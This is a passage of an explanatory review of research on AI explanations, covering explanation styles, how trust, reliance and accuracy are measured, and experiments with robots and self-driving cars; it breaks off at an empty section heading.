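# How the effect of AI explanations depends on the setting: robots, self-driving cars and medical diagnosis

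## What does an AI explanation contain, and how is it judged to work?

Explainable AI is the branch of AI research that tries to show people why a system reached a decision. It began with expert systems, programs that followed hand-written rules and could list the rules they had used. Interest faded and then returned with machine learning, because nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from a trained model. Most researchers in the field hope that people who understand a system will trust it and then use it well.

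People want AI explanations for different purposes. When a warehouse robot stops in an aisle, a worker wants to know whether to wait or walk round it. When a self-driving car brakes hard, its passenger wants to know why. When clinical decision support (software that advises clinicians on diagnosis or treatment) flags a scan, a radiologist has to decide whether to agree. These are different settings, meaning applications with their own tasks, users, stakes and time limits. An explanation that helps in one setting may do nothing in another, or may do harm. Comparing results across settings requires knowing what kind of explanation people saw and what the researchers counted as success.

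### Explanation styles

The form an explanation takes is its style. The main styles are these:

| Style | What it contains | An invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | All the factors behind a decision | Delivery robot: "Took the back corridor because the lift was full, the hall floor was wet, the battery was low and the parcel was due at noon." |
| Contrastive | A comparison with a different outcome, in another person's case or at another time | Car: "Braked at this crossing and not at the last one because here a pedestrian had stepped off the kerb." |
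| Counterfactual | What would have had to be different for the outcome to change | Diagnosis: "With a mole under 5 mm across, the rating would have been low risk." |
| Feature-based | How much each input mattered, to the model overall (feature importance) or in this case (feature contribution) | Diagnosis: "Blood pressure added 12 points to this patient's risk score and age added 7." |
| Example-based | Similar past cases and their outcomes | Diagnosis: three earlier X-rays that resemble the new one, each with its confirmed diagnosis |
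| Heatmap | An overlay that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the model | Diagnosis: a red patch over the lower left lung |

Some of these types of explanation overlap. A heatmap shows which regions of an image mattered to the model's output, much as a feature-based explanation shows which inputs mattered. The two kinds of feature-based explanation can also give different results. For example, age may weigh heavily in a heart disease model overall but hardly affect one patient's score.

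*Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation styles by what they compare and how much they include. A contrastive explanation compares the user with someone else who got the opposite outcome, or with the user's own past, when the outcome was the opposite. A counterfactual explanation compares the user with a hypothetical version of themselves. Both types mention only the few factors that differ, while a complete explanation covers every cause. Example-based explanations point to similar people who got the same outcome.

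### Miller's account of human explanation

Much of the enthusiasm for short, comparative explanations comes from one review of the social sciences. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017; journal version 2019), Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. Miller complained that AI researchers had been designing explanations by their own intuition, although philosophers and psychologists had studied explanation for decades.

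Two of Miller's findings have had the most influence. The first is that explanations are contrastive. People mostly ask why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers call the event that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. For example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. The second finding is that explanations are selective. People pick one or two causes from many, and listeners rarely expect the full set. Miller adds that causes persuade people better than probabilities do, and that people fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

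Contrast makes it possible to select which facts an explanation includes. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of small creatures. A complete account of why one picture shows a spider has to cover how many legs, eyes and wings the creature has, and its lack of a stinger. An account of why it shows a spider rather than a beetle only has to mention that the creature has eight legs and beetles have six.

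A foil is easy to confuse with a counterfactual. A foil is a different outcome, while a counterfactual, in the theory of causation, is a case in which the event's cause was missing. The car's message in the table above compares two crossings where the car behaved differently. A counterfactual message would instead describe the change at the current crossing that would have let the car drive on.

Building machines on this model raises difficulties. People usually leave the foil unspoken, so the system has to ask for it or guess. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that if the foil is simply that the event did not happen, answering the question means giving all the causes again, so assuming that foil does not solve the problem. Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller also discusses, deny that every why-question has a foil. They hold that someone who is merely curious may want the whole causal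 story, and that contrastive questions typically come from surprise.

Miller's evidence is mostly about people explaining things to other people. The same habits plausibly carry over to machines, but this needed testing, and Ahn and colleagues found that contrastive explanations were not the most preferred or best understood in general. Selectivity has also been questioned. In *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues (2023) cite work by Zemla and colleagues in which people preferred explanations that gave several causes.

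### What studies measure

Researchers judge whether an explanation worked in at least six ways, including preference, satisfaction and trust. Preference is which of two explanations a person would choose. Satisfaction is how content they are with the explanation they got, usually measured by asking them to rate their agreement with a few statements. Trust is the user's stated confidence in the system itself, which is also normally measured with a questionnaire.

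Some studies measure understanding by asking people whether they understood. The survey by Wachowiak and colleagues describes two stricter methods that test it. In one, the user predicts what the system will do in a new case. In the other, the user sees a case with its outcome and names a change that would have altered that outcome.

Reliance is what users do with the system's advice, regardless of what they say about it. Appropriate reliance means following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. Reliance is hard to measure because users can agree with advice without relying on it, as when a doctor has already spotted the fracture that the software reports. To address this, 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) had people answer alone,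 then showed them the advice and let them change their answer. Ten of the 22 used a scoring method from 2023 that counts only the cases where the first answer and the advice conflicted.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* also uses the first answer to calculate how well the pair would do if someone combined the human's information and the AI's in the best possible way. Researchers can then compare real users with this upper limit. But the two-step method has drawbacks. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that many real decisions include no separate human judgment before the AI's, and that people may cling to an answer once they have given it.

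Task performance covers the share of right decisions, the time taken and the number of errors avoided. An explanation can improve one of these and worsen another. If a robot explains its plan so that a worker can catch mistakes, the job will probably take longer but contain fewer mistakes.

None of the six shows whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches how the model reached its decision. A fluent explanation can satisfy everyone even if it has little to do with that process. Researchers have to test faithfulness on the model, because users' ratings and results cannot show it.

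### Why a gain on one measure need not bring a gain on another

An experiment on food shows that liking an explanation is different from deciding well with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 plates of food and asked whether the fat content of each exceeded a given level. A simulated AI gave its own answer, which was right three times in four. For half the plates it added an example-based explanation, pictures of similar plates, and for the other half it listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

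Of the 65 people who saw explanations, 65% put more trust in the AI that listed ingredients and 63% preferred it. But when the AI was wrong, people reached the right answer 63% of the time with the example plates and 48% with the lists. When the AI was right, people did about equally well with either style.

A test of understanding would not have revealed this. In a companion experiment, 183 people had to predict the AI's answer instead of giving their own. They scored the same with both styles, and this time 62% preferred the examples. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that effort explains the reversal. People have to study an AI's explanation to predict its answer, but if they only have to make a decision, they can skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The team repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

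Later experiments on different tasks also found that ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation works. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age to start drawing US Social Security, the public pension. After each practice problem, one group read an informative explanation, another read an empty one that added nothing new, and a control group read none. The two explanation groups were equally satisfied, but in a test without help, the people who had read informative explanations earned larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups. They also made smaller raw errors than the control group, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. The empty explanations had no measurable benefit. The experiment tested learning, which is a different situation from that of a doctor or driver with advice on the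 screen.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Graphionale*, found that people gave worse ratings to the explanations that better helped them judge when to trust a language model. They gave 204 people the model's reasons either as text or as a diagram of linked arguments. On verbal problems, people's trust matched whether the model was right more closely with diagrams than with text, but they found the diagrams more demanding and less satisfying. On visual problems, their trust matched less closely with diagrams, but they found the diagrams more engaging and more helpful.

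Trust and reliance can also differ for more ordinary reasons. A nurse with thirty seconds to decide may follow software she distrusts, while a surgeon may ignore software he trusts because he is confident in his own judgment. Schoeffer and colleagues conclude that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance when time pressure, perceived risk or self-confidence also affects the decision. Two studies of the same explanation can therefore reach opposite conclusions if one measures trust and the other measures reliance.

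### From reliance to accuracy

Even reliance and accuracy can part ways, and here the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a decision has two possible answers. The AI is right with probability *p*. The user follows right advice at rate *a* and overrules wrong advice at rate *b*. With only two answers, overruling a wrong one always produces the right one, so:

**accuracy = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b***

Schoeffer and colleagues use the same sum, correct following plus correct overruling. In their example, an AI is right in seven decisions out of ten and a user follows it seven times. If the user follows it in the seven decisions it gets right, and overrules it in the other three, accuracy is 100%. If the three pieces of advice the user overrules are all correct, accuracy is 40%. A user who follows the AI seven times in ten but cannot tell good advice from bad can expect 58%, less than the 70% from following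 it every time.

A hypothetical explanation makes the AI more convincing. It raises *a* from 0.85 to 0.93, so users reject less good advice, but lowers *b* from 0.60 to 0.40, so they catch fewer errors.

| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 80% | 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 75% |
| With the explanation | 0.8 × 0.93 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 82.4% | 0.6 × 0.93 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 71.8% |

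Even when people respond to it in the same way, the same explanation helps with the more accurate AI system and harms with the less accurate one. The benefit and harm balance when the AI is right about 71% of the time. Above that accuracy, the extra good advice that people accept outweighs the errors they miss.

Accuracy in the left-hand column rises only because most of the advice is good. The explanation made users worse at telling good advice from bad. Before it, they followed right advice 85% of the time and wrong advice 40% of the time, a gap of 45 points. Afterwards the figures were 93% and 60%, a gap of 33 points. A researcher who recorded only how often people followed the AI would see an increase with both systems, from 76% to 86% and from 67% to 80%, and could not tell that accuracy had fallen with one of them.

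Real users will not keep *a* and *b* fixed as the AI changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people soon depended too much on reliable automation and too little on unreliable automation. The formula also treats all errors alike, although a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary second scan.

Still, it fits the result of the food experiment. With an AI that was right 75% of the time, the rates that Buçinca and colleagues measured give an accuracy of 74% with example plates and 73% with ingredient lists, and they found no significant difference overall. If the AI had been right only half the time, the same rates would give a clearly higher accuracy with the examples (70.5%) than with the lists (64.5%). With an AI right 95% of the time, accuracy would be two points higher with the lists, provided that the small difference in how often people accepted correct advice (81%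 with the lists, 78% with the examples) was not due to chance.

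## When do a robot's explanations help the people around it?

Robots mostly have to explain their own behaviour. When a robot stops in a doorway, drops a cup or takes a longer route, someone nearby has to decide whether to wait, help or take over. Other robots give advice, such as whether a building is safe to enter, and their explanations serve the same purpose as those of any advisory software.

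Few of the experiments use a physical robot. According to the review *Explainable Agents Through Social Cues* (2020), studies of robots as decision aids generally test a virtual agent shaped like a robot, and many studies of interaction begin by describing a scene in which a robot explains itself. These methods can show whether people understand an explanation and what they think they would do with it, but not whether a worker busy with a task would listen, or whether people find advice harder to refuse when the robot giving it is looking at them.

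### When people want an explanation

In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024), Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues showed 186 people 16 videos of a robot to find out which situations call for an explanation. They registered their plan in advance. The videos covered seven types of situation: success, error, inability, uncertainty, inefficient behaviour, a breach of social norms and unforeseen circumstances. In one, the robot tries to fetch some crisps that are too high for it to reach. In another, it drives between two people who are talking, and both have to step back.

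People then rated six things the robot might do next: apologise, explain why it had acted that way, say what was happening, say what it would do next, ask for help, or carry on without comment. Explaining why was among the two highest-rated responses in every type of situation except ordinary success, while the other responses suited far fewer situations. Demand for an explanation differed significantly between situations. In STAI CDT's *Lennart Wachowiak has paper accepted to HRI2024* (2024), a notice from a doctoral training programme, Wachowiak gave two examples of situations with a strong case for explaining, one where a robot breaks a social norm and one where it is unsure how to carry out a request. People's general attitude towards robots did not predict what they wanted. The study measured only people's preferences, and they had nothing at stake.

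People seem to want an explanation when a robot fails, however the failure looks. In *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020), 372 people watched videos of Baxter, a two-armed robot, failing to hand over a cup that was slightly out of reach. The six versions differed in how the robot moved and whether it shook its head. Participants thought the robot should explain itself in all six, but they asked why it had disobeyed if it shook its head without moving its arm, and what it was trying to do if it kept moving its arm.

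In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 students and academics about a kitchen robot, which they saw only in a still image. Participants wanted explanations when the robot's behaviour surprised them, even if nothing had failed, and they preferred concise ones that clearly stated its intent. This agrees with Van Bouwel and Weber's view that contrastive questions typically come from surprise.

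Participants in *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019) judged an AI agent playing the arcade game Frogger. After unexpected behaviour, they preferred more detailed explanations that covered the agent's strategy, because they wanted to see the world from its point of view. After a failure, they were more interested in how to fix it. The best length for an explanation may therefore depend on what the listener plans to do next.

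People also want to ask robots questions other than "why?" Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, collected 1,893 questions that 100 people would ask a household robot, and sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories. Sometimes the robot should perhaps say nothing. Nayyar et al. (2020) point out that a robot guiding people out of a burning building might win their trust by explaining its route, but might also slow them down. Human emergency staff learn to avoid conversation for that reason.

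To follow these preferences, a robot first has to recognise the situation it is in. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-4 written descriptions of the 16 videos and asked it for the same ratings. Its ratings correlated strongly with people's, at 0.82 on average, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. When the team gave it still frames and transcripts instead, it described only half of the videos correctly and the correlation fell to 0.57. It did not detect, for instance, that the robot had forced people out of its way.

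GPT-4 also overrated running commentary from the robot. On a five-point scale, it rated saying what was happening and saying what would happen next 1.8 points higher than people did. The models tested dated from 2023 and early 2024, so the video result is probably weak evidence about current ones. But better vision alone would not stop a model from overrating commentary.

Language models also make it easy to give a robot fluent explanations that do not reflect why it acted. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) collected the explanations people expected from robots that looked human to different degrees. Some cited what the robot knew or had noticed, but others cited wants and feelings, such as that it "was fed up of being inside". A language model could produce that explanation, but the listener would still not know which sensor reading or rule had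 sent the robot outdoors. One approach, described in *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), is to tie the model's wording to an ontology, a formal description of concepts and how they relate.

### Explaining a failure

People may want an explanation that doesn't help them. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested whether explanations help laypeople get a stuck robot going again. Participants watched a simulated robot fail to carry objects, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The object might be missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other things, or the robot itself might be faulty. Participants first diagnosed six failures unaided. They then diagnosed twelve more, with or without an explanation, and each time had to identify both the cause and the solution.

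The shortest explanations only named the step that had failed, for example that the robot could not find the object. Others added the context (the object was hidden from view), the last step that had worked, or both. People diagnosed the fault better when the explanation included context than when it only named the failed step or when there was no explanation. Context also helped them choose the solution, though this effect was less clear. Mentioning the last successful step helped too. Explanations with both worked best, and Das and colleagues found them especially valuable for internal faults, which people cannot see in the scene.

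Part of this result follows from the test's design, because someone who has just read that the object is hidden does not have to work that out. The effects were weaker for choosing a solution, which takes a further step. Each condition had only 13 to 15 people, and none of them had to repair anything.

In a second experiment, the team trained a neural network to write the explanations and moved the robot to an office. On average, versions of the network produced exactly the right explanation or description 82% of the time. The team then tested the best version with 41 people, 12 to 15 per condition. Those who read its explanations diagnosed faults better than those who read none, and about as well as those who read handwritten ones. They were also better at choosing solutions than those who read none, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). With groups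 this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between the network's explanations and the handwritten ones.

Other work on failure has mostly measured what people think of the robot. In *Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, people watched videos of robots failing an inspection task. Explanations that included history increased their trust and their confidence that they understood the robot, at least under some conditions. In *Influence of different explanation types on robot-related human factors* (2024), a study of robot navigation, people generally rated explanations that cited the constraints on the robot highly, but they rated apologetic explanations poorly on every measure.

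### Explaining advice

When a robot gives advice, researchers can check whether people follow it at the right times. For *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) built an online game in which a simulated robot scouts buildings for gunmen and chemical weapons. The player follows and decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. Putting on the gear takes time, but entering a dangerous building without it kills the player, and the team has to restart its search of the town.

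Each of the 140 players worked with one version of the robot on three missions of eight buildings each. The robot was either always right or had a faulty camera, which made it miss some gunmen and sometimes declare a dangerous building safe. Both kinds of robot gave either the verdict alone, the verdict with a confidence level ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), or the verdict with what the camera, microphone and chemical sensor had picked up.

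| | Verdict alone | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Faulty robot** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 92% | 87% |
| Advice followed | 74% | 85% | 82% |
| Missions completed | 52% | 97% | 94% |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| **Flawless robot** | | | |
| Correct decisions | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Advice followed | 93% | 88% | 93% |
| Missions completed | 77% | 95% | 92% |
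| Trust (1 to 7) | 6.4 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

With the faulty robot, both explanations significantly improved every measure in the table except how often people followed the advice. With the flawless robot, they made no significant difference to any measure. This is likely because the explanations could warn people about the faulty robot's errors. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up hostile talk, and the conflicting readings lowered the robot's confidence. A flawless robot makes no errors to warn about, so the best policy is to obey it.

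The second half of that finding is less certain than the first. Players completed more missions when the flawless robot explained itself, and with only 21 to 30 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real benefit.

The trust scores are more worrying, because people trusted a faulty robot that explained itself almost as much as a flawless one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the explanations made the faulty robot more useful, which is reasonable, since players could then work around its mistakes. But nobody could tell from the questionnaire that this robot was failing to detect gunmen.

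Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), in *Is It My Looks?*, ran a harder version with 61 students at a US military college. Each student worked with every type of robot over eight missions of 15 buildings, and every robot was wrong about three buildings per mission. The only explanation was the confidence figure. It raised correct decisions from 69% to 85%. Trust rose from 3.0 to 5.1 out of 7, yet students followed the advice less often, 79% of the time instead of 89%.

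These averages are enough to estimate the two rates in the formula for accuracy, *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The robot was right 80% of the time (*p*). Without the explanation, people must have accepted its correct advice about 86% of the time (*a*) and caught almost none of its errors (*b* close to zero). With the explanation, they accepted about 90% of correct advice and caught about two thirds of the errors. The explanation raised both rates, whereas one that merely made the robot more convincing would have raised the first and lowered the second.

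Here, too, people reported more trust in the robot but relied on it less. *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (2020) recommends measuring both trust and reliance, using a questionnaire and a record of what people do. Anyone who had used only the questionnaire would have expected people to follow the robot more.

People who were given the robot's confidence figure felt that they understood the robot better, but fewer of them could name the part that needed repair (28%, against 41% of those given no explanation). The researchers suspect that people without an explanation had to work out what was wrong. A confidence figure that falls when the robot is likely to be wrong is enough for someone deciding whether to put on body armour, but a technician who has to repair the robot needs something closer to what Das and colleagues tested.

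In the 2018 experiment, players at first trusted a dog-like robot less than a wheeled one, but the difference had disappeared by the second mission. Having the robot admit each mistake and promise to learn from it had no significant effect overall. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023), which used the same kind of task, again linked better explanations to better decisions when the robot's ability was low.

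Confidence scores do not always work as well. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared several explanation styles with 286 people, who answered written questions with help from a virtual agent. Counterfactual explanations performed well, while confidence scores performed badly. A confidence score can only help if it drops when the system is wrong, as the scouting robots' scores were designed to do. The agent in Silva's experiment had no body and only gave advice, so the results may apply to a robot that recommends an answer on a screen. They are much less informative about a robot that has just blocked a corridor, because people there have to make sense of a movement they have seen.

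### Explaining a plan or a skill

Several studies have examined which explanations make people trust what a robot is doing. In *A Tale of Two Explanations*, Edmonds and colleagues (2019) used human demonstrations to teach a robot to open medicine bottles. The robot could give a functional explanation, showing which step of the task it was on, or a mechanistic one, showing the forces at its hand. People who watched the robot on video trusted it more when they saw live displays of its internal decisions than when they read a written summary. The explanations that best fostered trust did not necessarily come from the parts of the system that contributed most to opening the bottle. An engineer who chose displays based on what viewers found reassuring could therefore leave out the parts that matter most to the robot's success.

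In *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) tested Miller's idea that explanations should be selective. They showed 100 people routes on grid maps, with no robot, and seven ways of explaining each route. Giving a reason for a move ("because it leads to the shortest route") raised people's ratings of their own understanding and of their trust that the information was correct. Describing only the critical moves lowered both ratings compared with listing every move, but people finished the shorter version faster.

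Selectivity therefore increased speed but reduced trust. That trade-off seems poor on a small map, but it might be worthwhile for a robot whose plan has thousands of steps, or for a self-driving car whose driver has seconds to react. Chen and colleagues call these explanations contrastive, but the explanations never mention the route not taken, so the experiment is weak evidence about explicit comparisons. They also did not test whether anyone could predict the robot's next move.

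### A robot across the table

Love, Andriella and Alenyà point out in *What Would I Do If...?* that most researchers test hand-picked explanations in controlled surroundings. They developed a way to generate counterfactual explanations automatically and in real time, and tried it "in the wild". Researchers at the University of Genoa ran their experiments in a laboratory, but used a physical robot.

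In *XAI in HRI* (Matarese, 2023), 22 people played Connect 4 against a computer with help from iCub, a humanoid robot. The player chose a move, iCub agreed or suggested another, and the player decided. In the last phase, iCub supported each suggestion with a counterfactual explanation, a picture of a board on which it would have made the player's move. For eleven players, the program picked the position closest to the current game from more than 11,000. For the other eleven, the picture came from roughly 200 positions saved from games the player and iCub had played together, so it was usually less like the current game.

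Pictures from shared games were more persuasive than pictures from the large stock, even though they were a looser match. Players who saw them switched to iCub's move significantly more often than they insisted on their own, while players who saw pictures from the large stock did not. The effect showed up among the seven players in the shared-games group who had won less than average when playing alone. Nobody had told the players where the pictures came from, and Matarese speculates that they recognised the shared history without realising it.

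Although people were persuaded, adding either type of explanation to iCub's suggestions did not significantly improve their results. They won about a quarter of their games alone and more with iCub's help, but never matched the program behind it, which won about 90% of its games. Deferring to a stronger player is sensible, but people failed to notice iCub's mistakes, and the most serious ones came in the opening moves, which matter most. Each group had only eleven people, so the finding needs repeating in a larger study.

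In a second Genoa experiment, people learned to run a simulated nuclear power plant. Some had a humanoid robot that gave advice and explained it, some had a computer that did the same, and some had no help. The people without help did best in the final test. They had caused more faults during training, and Matarese concludes that the expert advisers had kept the others from exploring. In the pension experiment by Shymanski and colleagues, informative explanations did help people learn, but they came after people had tried a problem, whereas the Genoa advisers could suggest a move beforehand. The unaided group had neither advice nor explanations, so the harm may have come from the advice rather than the explanations. Fitting the explanations to the learner made no difference to how much people learned.

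The power plant experiment also compared a humanoid robot with a computer screen. When the explanations were fitted to the learner, people followed the robot's advice significantly more often than the computer's. If this result holds up, online simulations underestimate how readily people follow advice from a robot in front of them, even when the advice is wrong.

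## When do explanations help the driver or passenger of a self-driving car?

Unlike a worker near a robot, someone in a self-driving car on a motorway cannot step away if the machine behaves oddly. How they can use an explanation depends on how much of the driving they are responsible for. The standards body SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). Up to Level 3, a human drives, supervises or stands ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no human help within the places and conditions its makers designed it for.

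A driver who shares control can act on an explanation by steering, braking or preparing to take over. A passenger in a Level 4 car has no advice to follow or overrule, so experiments with passengers mostly measure whether they trust the car, feel safe or wish they could take the wheel. In their review *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) concluded that it is still unclear how explanations should adapt to different users and levels of automation.

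### Drivers who share control

Much of the later work cites *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), an early experiment in which 64 university students drove a simulator built from half a Ford Mustang. On a 12-kilometre course, the car braked by itself for sudden hazards, such as debris or a jaywalker, and the students did the rest of the driving. When the car was about to brake, one group heard what it was doing ("Car is braking"), another heard the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), a third heard both and a fourth heard nothing. Koo and colleagues call the announcement a "how" message and the reason a "why" message.

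Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road most often, an average of 2.81 times. Drivers who also heard the reason did so least often, an average of 1.06 times. Hearing the reason alone was no different from hearing nothing. The experiment therefore supports adding a reason to an announcement, but gives little evidence that reasons improve driving in general.

Koo and colleagues suspect that the message "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention even to the steering, which the car never controlled. They also suggest that the message left drivers wondering why the car was slowing down, because it gave no reason. The experiment cannot distinguish between these two accounts.

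The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The team measured six aspects of safe driving, including collisions and speeding, and found a significant effect only on road-edge excursions. They report *p* < 0.01 for that effect, but their test statistic, F(1, 60) = 6.92, gives about 0.011. A common correction for testing six measures would require a value below 0.0083. With 16 drivers per group, the result is suggestive and needs repeating.

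Drivers who heard both messages felt worst and those who heard only the reason felt best, which differs from the pattern in their steering. Koo and colleagues think that the two messages together gave people too much to take in while driving. The *p* value is further off here, since the paper reports *p* < 0.001 but F(1, 60) = 5.90 gives about 0.018.

The reported averages also don't match the paper's description of the scale. The feelings score combined ratings of how anxious, annoyed and frustrated people were. According to the paper, it was an average on a ten-point scale, reversed so that a higher score meant better feelings. But the group reported to feel worst scored 15.57, and the group reported to feel best scored 11.75. These figures make sense only if they are unreversed sums of the three ratings. If so, the paper describes the result correctly and only mislabels the scale.

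If both findings hold, drivers drove most safely with the message they liked least. A designer who relied on drivers' preferences would therefore have picked a less safe message. Relying on preferences would also have led to the wrong choice in the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

Later work also suggests that drivers can take in only a limited amount of information. In *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations*, 82 people in a simulator had to take over from an automated car in urgent situations. Spoken explanations generally led to the best takeovers, and explanations that used two types of display worked better than those that used one or three. In *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems*, Kaufman (2025) tested an AI coach that taught people to drive a racing car, and concluded that the coach's messages had to suit the task and the learner's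 mental limits.

### What a passenger needs to know

Passengers may not need reasons at all. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested visual explanations in vehicles on real roads, using mixed reality to add graphics to the view. The graphics showed what the car had perceived, where its attention lay, or both. Showing what the car had perceived improved passengers' trust, feeling of safety and awareness of the situation without adding mental effort, even though the display did not explain why the car acted as it did.

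This seems to conflict with the result from Koo and colleagues, whose drivers did worst when they weren't given a reason. One difference is that "Car is braking" describes the car's action, while the display on the road showed what the car might be reacting to. Someone who can see that the car has detected a cyclist can usually work out why it is slowing down. Miller's account of explanation would predict this, since people need only the cause they are missing.

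Passengers also have attention to spare for explanations. Jin, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Explanation Design on User Perception in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, showed 270 people short videos from inside a simulated self-driving car. In one version, the car reported only its status or decision. A "rational" version added a neutral reason, and an "emotional" version gave the same information in soothing, sympathetic language.

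Rational explanations lowered perceived risk by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, and emotional ones lowered it by 0.34. Both also made people feel better, and the emotional version had the larger effect. Trust differed between versions too, but people were no more willing to use such a car.

Jin's comparison between the status message and the rational explanation resembles Koo's comparison between "Car is braking" and the double message. Adding the reason made Koo's drivers feel worse and Jin's viewers feel better. The two experiments differ in many ways, but their results are consistent with reasons being a burden mainly for people who are also driving.

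The success of soothing language is harder to interpret. A passenger who can do nothing about a hazard may be better off calm. But the same language would presumably calm passengers in a car that drove badly, and the experiment did not test one. In *TimelyTale* (2024), Kim, Hwang and colleagues argue that explanations should match passengers' trust to what the car can do, not simply raise it. Even passengers who never touch the wheel can trust the car too much, for example by choosing to ride in weather it cannot handle.

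### When the explanation is wrong

When a self-driving car tells passengers what it has detected, they can also notice its mistakes. Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *A transparency paradox?*, asked whether passengers would be happier with explanations too vague to reveal these mistakes. In virtual reality, 39 people each took three rides of about four minutes. The car always obeyed the rules and avoided collisions.

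On one ride, the explanations were vague. They described every pedestrian as a "road user", everything from a bicycle to a car as a "vehicle", and a traffic light of any colour as a "traffic sign". On the other two rides, the explanations were specific. On one of these, 1 of the 22 explanations was visibly wrong, describing a car as a van. On the other, 12 of the 24 were wrong, for instance describing a pedestrian as a cyclist or a green light as switched off.

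Passengers' anxiety averaged 2.8 out of 7 with vague explanations, 2.8 with specific explanations that were nearly perfect, and 3.9 with specific explanations when half of them were wrong. Their feelings of safety averaged 4.9, 4.9 and 3.9 in the same order, though only the difference between the two sets of specific explanations was statistically significant. Their wish to take over averaged 2.8, 3.3 and 3.9, and only the difference between the vague explanations and the specific ones with many errors was significant.

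Vague explanations therefore had no clear advantage over specific ones that were almost always right. They did spare passengers the anxiety that came with frequent errors, but only by hiding those errors, since they would sound the same whether the car recognised everything or often confused pedestrians with cyclists. Omeiza and colleagues point out that remote operators and developers need to know about such errors, and recommend giving different people different levels of detail. Every ride included explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether passengers would have been just as calm without them.

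Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, measured the negative effect of wrong explanations when the driving stays the same. Each of 232 people watched nine driving scenes three times each, with a different explanation each time. The team later dropped three of the 27 versions because the car had not driven perfectly, leaving 24.

| | Action and reason right | Action right, reason wrong | Action and reason wrong |
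|---|---|---|---|
| Example, as the car slows for a pedestrian | "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." | "Braking, a cyclist is crossing the road." | "Merging right, a cyclist is crossing the road." |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0 to 10) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 2.8 |
| Comfort relying on the car (0 to 10) | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0 to 10) | 6.4 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Would rely on the car rather than take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

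People rated the car's driving lower even though it drove just as well. Kaufman and colleagues found this surprising, but it may be reasonable. If a car reports a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, it may well have misidentified the pedestrian, which is a fair reason to doubt how it will drive at the next junction.

An error in the explanation is evidence of an error in the car's driving system only if the explanation accurately reflects how the system made its decision. If a separate language model writes the explanation, the error may be only in the text, and a passenger cannot tell whether it is.

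False statements about the car's own action also lowered people's confidence and satisfaction more when the car would have crashed if it had acted as described. In these cases, people's confidence in its driving was a further 0.45 points lower, and their satisfaction with the explanation was a further 0.46 points lower. Their comfort fell too, but not significantly, and their choice between relying on the car and taking control did not change measurably.

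The method probably made errors easier to notice than they would be on a real journey, because people saw the same scene three times and could compare the explanations. Even so, driving explanations are unusually easy to check, since anyone with basic driving knowledge can compare them with the road. Seeing these errors did not change people's general trust in self-driving cars, which the team measured before and after, but it left them feeling that they understood the cars' decisions less well.

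### When to speak

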